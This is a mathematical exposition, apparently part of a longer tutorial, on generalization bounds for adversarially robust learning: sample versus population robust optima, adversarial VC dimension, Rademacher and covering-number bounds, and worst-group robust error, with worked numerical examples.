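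The classifier ĥ that robust ERM returns depends on the sample, just as the choice of ordinary ERM does, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. If it did, we could conclude that OPT_D is at most OPT_S plus the same margin, because ĥ is in H and therefore OPT_D ≤ R_D(ĥ). With ten examples in the two-point problem, the threshold a = 0.3, fixed in advance, has a sample robust error of 0.3 or less with probability 17%. For the classifier that robust ERM returns, the probability is 34%, because it benefits from an imbalance in either direction.

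With a large H the problem can be far worse. Let D draw a whole number from 1 to a million and then toss a fair coin for the label, and let the adversary shift the number by up to 0.2. Nobody can predict a coin, so OPT_D = 0.5 for each of the following classes. With 100 examples, the expected sample optimum depends heavily on H:

| H | OPT_D | Expected OPT_S |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 500,000.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
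| All thresholds "label 1 from a upwards" | 0.5 | about 0.425 |
| All classifiers | 0.5 | almost exactly 0 |

100 draws from a million numbers rarely include the same number twice, so the sample almost never gives one number two different labels, and the class of all classifiers can fit it. For a larger sample, we can lengthen the range of whole numbers and keep OPT_S near 0. Therefore, no upper bound on OPT_D − OPT_S can depend only on m and δ. It must also depend on how many patterns of robust loss H can produce on the sample. Although the average of OPT_S rises with the sample size, it need not come close to OPT_D at any size we can collect in practice.

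Ahmadi and colleagues need both kinds of argument to analyse their repeated calls to ERM. They first show that the resulting majority vote has a sample robust error of at most 2 · OPT_S + ε/2. They can then replace OPT_S with OPT_D + ε/8 using only Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 32 · ln(1/δ)/ε² examples for any H, or about 9,600 when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They also have to bound the vote's population robust error. Because the vote depends on the sample, they use uniform convergence over every vote the algorithm could have returned, and the number of examples this requires grows with both d and k.

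### What a practitioner can infer from a low sample optimum

A practitioner who finds that OPT_S = 0.42 on 100 examples cannot conclude that some classifier in H has a population robust error of about 0.42. In the two-point problem, no classifier has a population robust error below 0.5, yet about 13% of samples of this size have an OPT_S of 0.42 or less.

The one-sided bound implies, with 95% confidence, that OPT_D is at least OPT_S minus the margin of 0.122, which is 0.298 here. This lower limit is informative when OPT_S is high. If OPT_S is below the margin, the limit is negative and rules nothing out.

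To get an upper bound on OPT_D, the practitioner needs either a limit on the size of H or fresh data. The two-point problem has infinitely many thresholds, but they produce only three patterns of robust loss, one for each row of the first table, so the margin for three fixed classifiers applies. That margin is 0.143 at 95% confidence, so OPT_D is at most 0.563. If H produces too many patterns for this approach, the practitioner can test ĥ on examples that were not used to choose it. Suppose ĥ has a robust error of 0.5 on 1,000 fresh examples. Then, with 95% confidence, R_D(ĥ) is at most 0.539, and so is OPT_D, because ĥ belongs to H.

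Fresh samples can also help estimate how far a fixed classifier h in H is from the best in H. Mak and colleagues use the difference R_S(h) − OPT_S, computed on a new sample, because its expected value is never below the excess, R_D(h) − OPT_D. On average, the difference overstates the excess by exactly the bias of the sample optimum. For a = 0.3 in the two-point problem, the excess is 0, but the difference averages 0.123 on samples of ten and 0.040 on samples of 100. A small average is therefore good evidence that h is close to the best in H, but a large one may be mostly bias.

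These calculations all require computing OPT_S, which is rarely possible for a deep network. Training may stop at a network whose sample robust error is well above OPT_S, so subtracting the margin from that error does not give a valid lower bound on OPT_D. An attack gives only a lower bound on the network's sample robust error, so the error rate it finds can be higher or lower than OPT_S. A certificate gives an upper bound on the network's sample robust error, and therefore on OPT_S. But a low upper bound on OPT_S is not evidence of a low OPT_D unless H is small enough relative to the sample.

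## For which perturbation sets does sample robust error track population robust error?

How far OPT_S can fall below OPT_D depends on how many patterns of robust loss H can produce on a sample. Each classifier h in H defines a function that maps an example (x, y) to the robust loss ℓ(h; x, y), and these functions form the *robust loss class*. R_S(h) is the sample average of h's function and R_D(h) is its expectation, so the size of H affects uniform convergence for robust error only through the size of the robust loss class.

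We can again measure this size with a VC dimension. Let v be the largest number of labelled examples on which H produces every possible pattern of robust losses. Without an adversary, v = d, because each way of classifying the examples gives a different pattern of mistakes.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal call v the adversarial VC dimension in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018). They replace each h with a corrupted classifier, which outputs a label at x if h gives that label to everything in U(x), and otherwise outputs a special symbol that always counts as a mistake. The ordinary error of the corrupted classifier equals the robust error of h, so the standard proofs for ordinary error apply. With probability at least 1 − δ, robust ERM then comes within ε of OPT_D once m is of order (v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

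The adversary can make v smaller than d. If any input may replace any other, only the two constant classifiers can ever have a robust loss of 0, so H produces at most three patterns of robust loss on any sample. Shattering two examples requires four patterns, so v is at most 1. But v can also be infinite when d = 1, as Montasser's construction shows, so bounding v requires knowing something about U as well as d.

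### Finite perturbation sets

If U(x) has at most k elements for every x, we can prove by counting that v is at most of order d log k. Ahmadi and colleagues credit this lemma to *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022).

Take m examples on which H produces all 2^m patterns of robust loss, and list every input that the adversary could substitute for any of them. The list has at most mk entries. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, H labels it in at most (emk/d)^d ways. (We can assume m ≥ d, since otherwise there is nothing to prove.) Once we know how h labels the list, we know its robust loss on all m examples, because the loss on an example is 1 exactly when h mislabels one of that example's entries. So H produces at most (emk/d)^d patterns, and therefore

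2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in m and the right side only like a power, so m can't be large. Write u = m/d and take logarithms to base 2:

u ≤ log₂(ek) + log₂ u.

For u ≥ 4, log₂ u is at most u/2, which gives u ≤ 2 log₂(ek). For k ≥ 2 the right-hand side is above 4, so the inequality also holds when u < 4. Hence

v ≤ 2d · log₂(ek) for k ≥ 2.

For d = 10, solving the original inequality numerically gives v ≤ 116 for k = 100 and v ≤ 189 for k = 10,000. For k = 1 it gives v ≤ 30, but the true value is 10, so the counting argument is loose by a factor of three even without an adversary.

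*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) makes the same argument with a cruder version of Sauer-Shelah, which gives on the order of (mk)^d labellings. This version doesn't divide by d inside the bracket, so the result is O(d log(dk)). The difference hardly matters when d = 10 but can matter for a class with millions of parameters.

### Two-sided bounds on the difference of optima

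We already have one side. By Hoeffding's inequality, OPT_S is unlikely to exceed OPT_D by much, whatever H and U(x) are. For the other side, recall that OPT_D − OPT_S is never larger than the train-test gap of robust ERM. A limit on the gap that holds for all of H at once therefore limits OPT_D − OPT_S too. Let N be the largest number of patterns of robust loss that H produces on m examples. A standard form of uniform convergence, with explicit constants, limits every gap to √(2 ln N/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2. We now insert N ≤ (emk/d)^d and give each side half of the failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

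OPT_S − OPT_D ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

OPT_D − OPT_S ≤ √(2d · ln(emk/d)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

For d = 10 and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| m | OPT_S − OPT_D, any k | OPT_D − OPT_S, k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.378 | 0.495 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.139 | 0.172 | 0.199 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

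Guaranteeing that OPT_D is at most 0.1 above OPT_S takes about 21,000 examples for k = 1, 32,000 for k = 100 and 43,000 for k = 10,000. Each hundredfold increase in the number of alterations adds about 11,000 examples, so an adversary with 10,000 options requires only about twice as many examples as no adversary.

A small robust loss class is sufficient but not necessary for the two optima to be close. In the earlier memorization problem, both optima were 0 even though some classifiers in H had a train-test gap close to 1.

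The cheap dependence on k also assumes that the learner can run robust ERM and stay inside H. The majority vote that Ahmadi and colleagues build from ordinary ERM combines T = 32 ln k/ε² classifiers, about 14,700 of them for k = 100 and ε = 0.1. T classifiers can label the list of altered inputs in up to (emk/d)^(dT) ways, which multiplies ln N by T. Attias and colleagues study a random choice from a mixture of classifiers in H, and their sample size grows in proportion to k. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithmic factors, the requirements compare as follows:

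| Learner | Order of m | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ERM | d ln k/ε² | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| Majority vote (Ahmadi and colleagues) | d (ln k)²/ε⁴ | 2.1 million | 8.5 million |
| Random choice (Attias and colleagues) | dk/ε² | 100,000 | 10 million |

The three guarantees are not identical, since the one for the vote allows twice OPT_D. Still, replacing robust ERM with something easier to compute can increase the amount of data needed far more than enlarging U(x) does.

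### Norm balls and linear classifiers

A norm ball around a digital image is finite, so the lemma applies to it. With ρ = 8/255 and 3,072 pixel values, k is up to 17^3072 and ln k is about 8,700. Even for d = 10, the upper bound on OPT_D − OPT_S then stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the sample has about 176,000 examples. If pixel values are real numbers, k is infinite and the lemma gives no bound. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes this objection to the finite-set bound, since the usual definition of an adversarial attack allows infinitely many alterations.

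For linear classifiers, we can do much better by using geometry. Let the inputs have n coordinates, let h output the sign of w·x − b, and let the labels be −1 and 1 for the rest of this section. These classifiers, also known as halfspaces, have d = n + 1 without an adversary. Cullina and colleagues prove that v is also n + 1 for balls of any norm and radius, which settled an open question about halfspaces.

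We can see why v is no larger from a short argument. For an adversary who may add any vector from a norm ball of radius ρ, the robust loss on (x, y) is 0 exactly when

y(w·x − b) > ρ‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\* is the largest change in w·x that a vector of norm 1 can cause. (For the pixel-wise ball, ‖w‖\* is Σ|wᵢ|. Points on the boundary count as mistakes.) Take any n + 2 examples. The vectors yᵢ(xᵢ, −1) have n + 1 coordinates, so some combination of them with coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, equals zero. We can choose the signs so that the cᵢ add up to 0 or more, and then at least one is positive. Applying the combination to any classifier gives

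Σ cᵢ · yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) = 0.

Suppose a halfspace has robust loss 0 exactly on the examples with positive cᵢ. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) is above ρ‖w‖\* on these examples and at most ρ‖w‖\* on the others. The sum is therefore strictly greater than ρ‖w‖\* · Σcᵢ, which is at least 0. This contradicts the equation, so no halfspace produces this pattern, and v is at most n + 1. Conversely, if we take n + 1 points that halfspaces can shatter and spread them far enough apart, the adversary can't move any point across the boundaries, so halfspaces still produce every pattern.

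The result also covers an adversary that can move an input without limit in some direction, for example by setting one sensor reading to any value. A classifier whose output depends on that reading then always has robust loss 1. Cullina and colleagues show that each such independent direction lowers v by one. They also construct other classes and adversaries for which v is arbitrarily larger or smaller than d.

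For linear classifiers on 3,072 pixel values, v = 3,073. The bound N ≤ (em/v)^v then limits OPT_D − OPT_S to 0.69 at 95% confidence with 50,000 examples, and lowering that limit to 0.1 takes about 5.3 million examples. These figures are poor, but they are the same with and without the adversary. OPT_D can still rise with the radius, so an adversary can increase the best achievable error without making the best linear classifier harder to find from data.

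*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a proper learner succeeds if H and its flip sets both have finite VC dimension, a condition that also covers classes other than halfspaces. The flip set of h is the set of inputs x for which U(x) contains a point that h labels differently from x, so the adversary can flip the prediction. If x belongs to U(x), the robust loss is 1 exactly when h mislabels x or x lies in the flip set. The number of loss patterns is then at most the number of labellings that H produces multiplied by the number that the flip sets produce, so v is finite if both VC dimensions are. For example, with upward thresholds and shifts of up to 0.2, the flip sets are intervals of length 0.4, which have VC dimension 2. The paper states as a belief, without proof, that most natural classes and perturbation sets meet the condition.

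### Rademacher complexity

VC bounds have to hold for every distribution, including the worst. Rademacher complexity instead depends on the sample at hand. Toss a fair coin σᵢ, worth −1 or 1, for each example. For a class F of functions,

Rad_S(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

This is large if, for every outcome of the coin flips, F contains a function that matches it. A class containing a single function has complexity 0, and a class that produces every pattern of 0s and 1s on the sample has complexity 1/2. A class that produces N such patterns has complexity at most √(ln N/(2m)). Twice this bound is the first term of the uniform convergence bound we used for finite sets.

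Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a classical theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F with values between 0 and 1 satisfies

population average ≤ sample average + 2 · Rad_S(F) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

They also note that the largest train-test gap in the class is at least Rad_S(F), up to constants. A better proof of uniform convergence therefore could not improve the rate.

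We can apply this to linear classifiers without a threshold b. Under the pixel-wise attack, the robust margin of w on an example is

min over z in U(x) of y(w·z) = y(w·x) − ρ · Σ|wⱼ|,

and the robust loss is 1 when this is 0 or less. To exploit the size of the margin, replace the robust loss with a ramp that is 1 up to a margin of 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of θ. The ramp is never below the robust loss, and its slope of 1/θ multiplies the complexity by at most 1/θ. So for every w in the class,

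R_D(w) ≤ (share of training examples with robust margin below θ) + (2/θ) · Rad_S(robust margins) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

However, examples with a small positive margin now count as mistakes, so the bound on OPT_D uses a sample quantity that is at least as large as OPT_S.

What does the adversary add to the complexity? For a given w, it subtracts the same amount, ρ · Σ|wⱼ|, from the margin of every example. This contributes −ρ · Σ|wⱼ| · (1/m) · Σσᵢ to the average inside the supremum. Large weights help here only if the coins come up mostly −1, and the expected gain is about 0.4ρM/√m, where M is the largest value of Σ|wⱼ| in the class. (The 0.4/√m is the same as in the bias of the two-point problem, since both come from how unevenly m coins fall.) Hence

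Rad_S(robust margins) ≤ Rad_S(ordinary margins) + about 0.4ρM/√m.

M depends on how we limit the weights. If the class contains all w with (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ W, then M = W · n^(1 − 1/p), which is W for p = 1, W√n for p = 2 and Wn if the only limit is on the largest weight. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this up to constants, so the dependence on the number of coordinates is unavoidable for every p above 1. They also prove that the robust complexity is never below the ordinary one.

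Suppose that n = 3,072, ρ = 8/255, m = 50,000 and p = 2, and that all pixel values are close to 0.5. Then the ordinary complexity is at most 0.124W, and the adversary adds 0.003W. If we set θ = W, the total margin of error is about 0.27 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.69 from the VC bound. But an image now counts as correct only if all its altered versions lie on the correct side of the boundary, at a Euclidean distance of at least 1 from it.

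The adversary contributes only a fortieth of the total here, even though its term grows with √n, because the ordinary term grows at the same rate. An image with n pixel values around 0.5 has a Euclidean length of 0.5√n, and the ordinary complexity is proportional to this length. The extra term dominates for large n only if we keep both ρ and the length of the images fixed. But an image of length 1 with 3,072 values has a typical value of 0.018, so an adversary with ρ = 8/255 (about 0.031) could erase the whole image. So for pixel-wise attacks of the usual strength on linear classifiers, the extra term does grow with dimension, but this doesn't by itself make robust learning need much more data than ordinary learning.

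Pranjal Awasthi, Natalie Frank and Mehryar Mohri extended the analysis in 2020 to balls in any r-norm, in which the adversary may add any vector whose r-norm is at most ρ. The largest drop in the margin is then ρ times the dual norm of w, and M becomes

W · max(1, n^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

The pixel-wise ball is the case r = ∞. When the perturbation ball and the limit on the weights are both Euclidean (r = p = 2), the exponent is 0 and the extra term doesn't depend on n. Whether dimension matters therefore depends on the match between the adversary's norm and the learner's. Against a pixel-wise adversary, a learner can remove the factor √n by limiting Σ|wⱼ| instead of the Euclidean norm of the weights.

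### Neural networks

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* also objects that the bounds in terms of v can't be computed. We have no formula for the smallest robust margin of a deep network, so we can't do the calculation used for linear classifiers either. *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning*, a 2022 paper by Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, notes that some earlier bounds avoided this difficulty by assuming a linear classifier and data from two Gaussian distributions.

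The usual tool for deep networks is a covering number, which is the number of functions we need so that every function in the class is within a small distance of one of them. Both of these papers use covering numbers, as did Zhuozhuo Tu, Jingwei Zhang and Dacheng Tao in 2019. In the simplest argument of this kind, a network has P parameters, confined to a ball of radius B, and changing the parameter vector by a distance s changes the network's margin by at most Λs at every input the adversary can reach. The smallest margin over U(x) then also changes by at most Λs, because if two functions are within Λs of each other everywhere, so are their minima. This bound holds for U(x) of any size, even infinite.

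It now suffices to place a grid of networks in the ball such that every network has a neighbour whose margins differ by at most τ. At most (1 + 2BΛ/τ)^P networks are enough. Hoeffding's inequality applies to all of them at once, as it did for a finite H, and with probability at least 1 − δ every network in the ball satisfies

R_D ≤ (share of training examples with robust margin at most 2τ) + √((P · ln(1 + 2BΛ/τ) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

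The factor 2τ appears because we pass from the network to its neighbour and back, losing τ each time.

For a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of the common image classifier ResNet-18, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the square root would be 10.5 even if the logarithm were only 1. This is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about 550 million images, 11,000 times as many. In practice the logarithm is larger. The sensitivity Λ of a deep network can be as high as the product of its layers' norms, and for 20 layers that can each double the length of their input, this product is about a million.

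Norm-based bounds depend on the sizes of the weights instead of the number of parameters, as our bound for linear classifiers did. But they multiply 1/√m by the product of the layer norms, which appears only inside a logarithm in bounds that count parameters. If the product is a million, product/√m falls below 1 only after 10¹² examples. Limiting the norms during training reduces the product but may exclude the networks that fit the data.

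Neither calculation is evidence that the train-test gap is large, since a bound above 1 is compatible with any gap. Neither explains why an adversary should increase the gap. In the parameter-counting bound, the radius ρ affects only Λ, which depends on the largest input the adversary can produce, so the bound is nearly the same with and without an attack. Yin and colleagues make a similar criticism of the VC result for halfspaces.

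For networks, some ordinary margin bounds depend only on the norms of the weight matrices and the data, but Yin and colleagues prove that under the pixel-wise attack the Rademacher complexity has a lower bound that grows explicitly with the input dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, they also prove an upper bound without this growth, provided that the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights is limited. The upper bound applies to a surrogate loss that is never below the true robust loss and is easier to compute. In their experiments, penalizing the sum of absolute weights reduced the robust train-test gap, and the gap grew with the input dimension. Both findings agree with the theory in direction, but the theory doesn't predict the size of the gap.

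## What changes when the worst-off group is what counts?

A classifier with an average robust error of 1% can still fail every time on some group. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose camera records a video while an attacker alters single frames. If the attack succeeds on 1% of the frames and these are scattered over the drive, the neighbouring frames can make up for them. If they are consecutive, the vision system fails for a whole stretch of road. In a video of 100 equally long segments, an average error of 1% may mean 1% in every segment, or 100% in one and 0% in the others. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) describes a similar danger in medicine, where a learner can reach a high overall accuracy even when its mistakes are concentrated on images of the rarer, more aggressive lung cancers.

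To rule this out, divide the input space X into g groups G₁, …, G_g, which depend on the input but not on its label. A classifier h has one robust error per group:

R_D(h | G_j) = E[ℓ(h; x, y) | x in G_j],

R_S(h | G_j) = average of ℓ(h; x, y) over the sample's n_j examples with x in G_j.

The worst-group optima are the lowest values that a classifier in H can give to the largest of these errors:

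OPT_max,D = min over h in H of max over j of R_D(h | G_j),

OPT_max,S = min over h in H of max over j of R_S(h | G_j).

*Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (Zhou and Bassily, 2024) sets out the same two problems for ordinary losses. According to *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023), practitioners usually solve the sample version, using training examples whose groups they know.

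### Two maxima with an average between them

The worst-group error takes a maximum twice, with an average in between. The adversary first picks the most damaging z for each example separately. We then average the resulting losses within each group and take the largest of these averages.

Suppose that 90% of photographs show daylight scenes and 10% night scenes, and that the adversary can choose among 13 rotations. A classifier mislabels exactly one rotation of 10% of the daylight photographs and of 30% of the night photographs, and makes no other mistakes. Its average error over all rotations is 0.9%. The maximum over rotations raises this to a robust error of 12%, and the maximum over groups raises it again, to 30%. Just as the maximum over k alterations can multiply an error by at most k, the maximum over groups can multiply it by at most 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the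 data, because a group with share γ and error r contributes γr to the average. Applying this to a classifier that attains OPT_D gives

OPT_D ≤ OPT_max,D ≤ OPT_D/γ.

In the earlier two-point problem, shifts of up to 0.6 let the adversary move both 0 and 1 to 0.5. If each input is its own group, every threshold fails completely on at least one group, so OPT_max,D = 1, although OPT_D = 0.5. The upper limit OPT_D/γ is also 1 here.

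Each group in this problem has a threshold with zero robust error on that group, but no single threshold has zero robust error on both. *Multi-group learning*, the subject of Tosh and Hsu's paper, compares the learner with the best classifier for each group separately. That benchmark would be 0 for both groups, and no classifier could come close to it on both, because it has to give 0.5 one label or the other. Ahmadi and colleagues use the weaker benchmark OPT_max and leave open whether a learner could match a stronger one under robust loss. Their learner also does not use group membership at test time, partly because membership may be a protected attribute. If the groups are types of object, such as stop signs and fire hydrants, identifying the group is the classifier's task.

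### One classifier looks worse on the sample than it is

We showed earlier that E[OPT_S] ≤ OPT_D. The proof relied on the fact that the sample robust error of a fixed classifier equals its population robust error on average. For the worst group this is no longer true. Fix the group sizes, with at least one example in every group. Each R_S(h | G_j) is then right on average, but the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed up:

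E[max over j of R_S(h | G_j)] ≥ max over j of R_D(h | G_j).

If H contains only h, this says that E[OPT_max,S] ≥ OPT_max,D, the reverse of the inequality for averages.

Suppose a sample has ten groups of 100 examples each, and h has a true robust error of 10% in every group. The number of failures in a group then follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. If F(k) is the probability that one group has at most k failures, all ten groups have at most k with probability F(k)^10. The largest of the ten counts therefore has an average equal to the sum of 1 − F(k)^10 over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on, which is 14.8. So the worst group's robust error on the sample averages about 15%, although no group has a true error above 10%. It exceeds 10% in 99.5% of samples.

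The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of examples per group. The average is 18.2% with 100 groups of 100 examples. It falls to about 11.5% with ten groups of 1,000 and to about 10.5% with ten groups of 10,000.

The bias is substantial only when several groups have true errors close to the largest. If one of the ten groups had a true error of 30% and the other nine stayed at 10%, that group would have the largest error in almost every sample, and the bias would nearly vanish. But near-ties are likely in a classifier that minimizes the largest group error, because lowering that error often raises the errors of other groups until some of them match it.

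### A larger class pulls the other way

Minimizing over H still lowers the sample value, as it did for averages, because the learner can pick a classifier that was lucky in all the groups. We can watch the two effects compete. Let each input consist of a group number and N readings. For label 1 a reading is normally 1, but with probability 10% it is a weak 0.6. For label 0 it is normally 0, or a weak 0.4 with the same probability. The readings are weak independently of one another. The adversary can shift every reading by up to 0.2, and H contains N classifiers, the i-th of which outputs 1 if reading i is at least 0.5. The adversary can push exactly the weak readings across 0.5, so each classifier has a robust error of 10% in every group, and OPT_max,D is 10% for any N. With ten groups of 100 examples, the sample optimum averages:

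| Classifiers in H | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[OPT_max,S] | 14.8% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 7.9% |

The bias changes sign somewhere between 100 and 1,000 classifiers, so a practitioner who doesn't know how rich H is relative to the groups can't tell whether OPT_max,S is too high or too low.

With a very rich class H, OPT_max,S can be close to zero even when OPT_max,D is large. In the earlier problem, each example drawn from D is a whole number from 1 to a million, with its label decided by a coin toss. If the groups are ten equal ranges of numbers and H contains all classifiers, OPT_max,D is 0.5, but with 100 examples per group OPT_max,S averages about 0.002.

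### The bound with ε/γ

Ahmadi and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the sample value can lie above OPT_max,D. They use joint probabilities, meaning the probability that an example lies in a group *and* the classifier fails on it. If p_D(j) and p_S(j) are the shares of group j in the population and in the sample, the joint probability is p_D(j) · R_D(h | G_j) in the population and p_S(j) · R_S(h | G_j) in the sample. The derivation assumes that these two differ by at most ε for every h in H and every group, that p_D(j) and p_S(j) also differ by at most ε, and that every group has at least a share γ of the sample.

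Let h\* be a classifier in H that attains OPT_max,D. For every group j:

1. By the assumption on joint probabilities, p_S(j) · R_S(h\* | G_j) ≤ p_D(j) · R_D(h\* | G_j) + ε.
2. Dividing by p_S(j) gives R_S(h\* | G_j) ≤ (p_D(j)/p_S(j)) · R_D(h\* | G_j) + ε/p_S(j).
3. Since p_D(j) ≤ p_S(j) + ε, the ratio p_D(j)/p_S(j) is at most 1 + ε/p_S(j).
4. Since p_S(j) ≥ γ and R_D(h\* | G_j) ≤ OPT_max,D, we get R_S(h\* | G_j) ≤ (1 + ε/γ) · OPT_max,D + ε/γ.

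The right-hand side of line 4 is the same for all groups, so it also limits the largest R_S(h\* | G_j). OPT_max,S can't exceed that largest error, because h\* is in H. Hence

OPT_max,S ≤ (1 + ε/γ) · OPT_max,D + ε/γ.

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and OPT_max,D = 0.10, the limit is 1.2 · 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.32, which is 22 percentage points above OPT_max,D. The gap is this large because we divide a deviation of one percentage point in the joint probabilities by the group's share of the sample, which is only a twentieth.

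Ahmadi and colleagues obtain ε from uniform convergence over classifiers and groups together. On any sample, the number of patterns of the event "x lies in G_j and h fails on it" is at most the number of robust loss patterns times the number of group patterns. The VC dimension of these events is therefore at most v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, plus the VC dimension of the collection of groups, up to logarithmic factors. This argument also covers overlapping groups, and even infinitely many groups.

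### The reverse inequality

Ahmadi and colleagues don't state a limit in the other direction, but their ingredients yield one. Let ĥ be a classifier in H that attains OPT_max,S, and let γ now be the smallest share of any group in the *population*. Start from p_D(j) · R_D(ĥ | G_j) ≤ p_S(j) · R_S(ĥ | G_j) + ε, divide by p_D(j), and use p_S(j) ≤ p_D(j) + ε. The same four lines, with D and S exchanged, give

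OPT_max,D ≤ (1 + ε/γ) · OPT_max,S + ε/γ.

As with the ordinary optima, Hoeffding's inequality for h\* is enough to give ε in the published direction, while the reverse direction needs uniform convergence over all of H. In the coin example with all classifiers, no useful ε exists for the reverse direction, and OPT_max,S is far too low.

For a population value of 0.10, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the reverse inequality gives a lower bound on OPT_max,S of (0.10 − 0.2)/1.2, which is negative. So the two limits together show only that OPT_max,S is between 0 and 0.32.

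### How tight is it?

The two assumptions about ε alone don't allow a tighter inequality than the published one. Suppose that a group makes up 6% of the population and 5% of the sample, and that h fails on 10% of the group in the population. The joint probability of being in the group and h failing is then 0.006 in the population. With ε = 0.01, it can be 0.016 in the sample, which makes the group's sample robust error 0.016/0.05 = 0.32, exactly the limit. If H contains only h and the other groups have lower sample robust error, this is OPT_max,S.

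But this sample is odd in a way that we can exclude. The examples on which h succeeds make up 5.4% of the population and 3.4% of the sample, a deviation of two points. If we require ε to limit the deviation for successes as well as for failures, the factor 1 + ε/γ disappears. (This refinement isn't in the paper by Ahmadi and colleagues.) If p_D(j) ≤ p_S(j), line 1 gives

p_S(j) · R_S(h\* | G_j) ≤ p_S(j) · R_D(h\* | G_j) + ε,

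and dividing by p_S(j) leaves R_S(h\* | G_j) ≤ R_D(h\* | G_j) + ε/p_S(j). If p_D(j) > p_S(j), the same steps applied to the successes show that the group's accuracy falls by at most ε/p_S(j), which is the same statement. So

OPT_max,S ≤ OPT_max,D + ε/γ,

and the reverse inequality loses its factor in the same way. In the example the limit drops from 0.32 to 0.30, so the factor was never the main problem.

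Most of the slack comes from ε. With 20 groups of 5% each, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees ε = 0.01 for h\* at 95% confidence once the sample has about 33,400 examples. The joint probability is about 0.005, and its estimate from a sample of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.0004, so ε is about 26 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for an event with probability 0.005 as for a coin toss, although the rare event's frequency varies far less between samples. Dividing by γ then magnifies the excess.

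### Conditioning on the size of each group

We can avoid the division by working inside each group. The following argument isn't in Ahmadi and colleagues' paper, but it uses only Hoeffding's inequality. Fix which examples of the sample belong to which group. The n_j examples in G_j are then independent draws from that group's own distribution, and h\* is a fixed classifier, so

Pr( R_S(h\* | G_j) − R_D(h\* | G_j) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2n_j t²).

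Let n be the size of the smallest group. The probability that this happens in at least one of the g groups is at most g · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

OPT_max,S ≤ OPT_max,D + √(ln(g/δ)/(2n)).

On the sample of 33,400 examples, where each group has 1,670, the margin is 0.042. The same data that gave a limit of 0.32 now give 0.142. For a harder test we can return to the ten groups of 100 examples and the single classifier with a robust error of 10%, where we know the exact distribution:

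| Method | Limit on OPT_max,S at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 18% |
| Conditioning on group sizes | 26% |
| Published bound, with ε from Hoeffding's inequality | 70% |

Most of the remaining difference between 26% and 18% arises because Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for error rates near 50%, where the number of failures in a group varies most.

The two methods also differ in how their sample sizes depend on γ. For a margin t, conditioning requires n = ln(g/δ)/(2t²) examples in the smallest group. If that group has its expected share, the whole sample needs

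m = ln(g/δ)/(2γt²).

The joint method, even without the factor 1 + ε/γ, needs ε = γt and therefore

m = ln(2g/δ)/(2γ²t²).

For 20 groups, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence:

| Share of the smallest group | Conditioning on group sizes | Joint probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,000 | 530,000 |
| 1% | 120,000 | 13 million |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 1.3 billion |

With conditioning, the smallest group has about 1,200 examples in every row. The 1/γ² in the last column comes from the method of proof. An inequality that accounts for the small variance of rare events, such as Bernstein's, gives an ε of order √(γ/m) for large samples. Dividing this by γ gives 1/√(γm), so the required sample size is again of order 1/γ.

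Tosh and Hsu published a more general form of the conditional argument, which also holds for infinite classes and overlapping groups. For an ordinary loss, they prove that with high probability every classifier's error in every group differs from its sample value by at most 9√(C/n_j), where C grows with the logarithm of the number of loss patterns and of group patterns. The theorem extends to robust loss if we replace each h by its corrupted classifier, whose ordinary error equals the robust error of h. However, the constant makes the margin much wider. For one classifier and 20 groups with 1,200 examples in the smallest, the margin is 0.86, compared with 0.05 from the direct argument.

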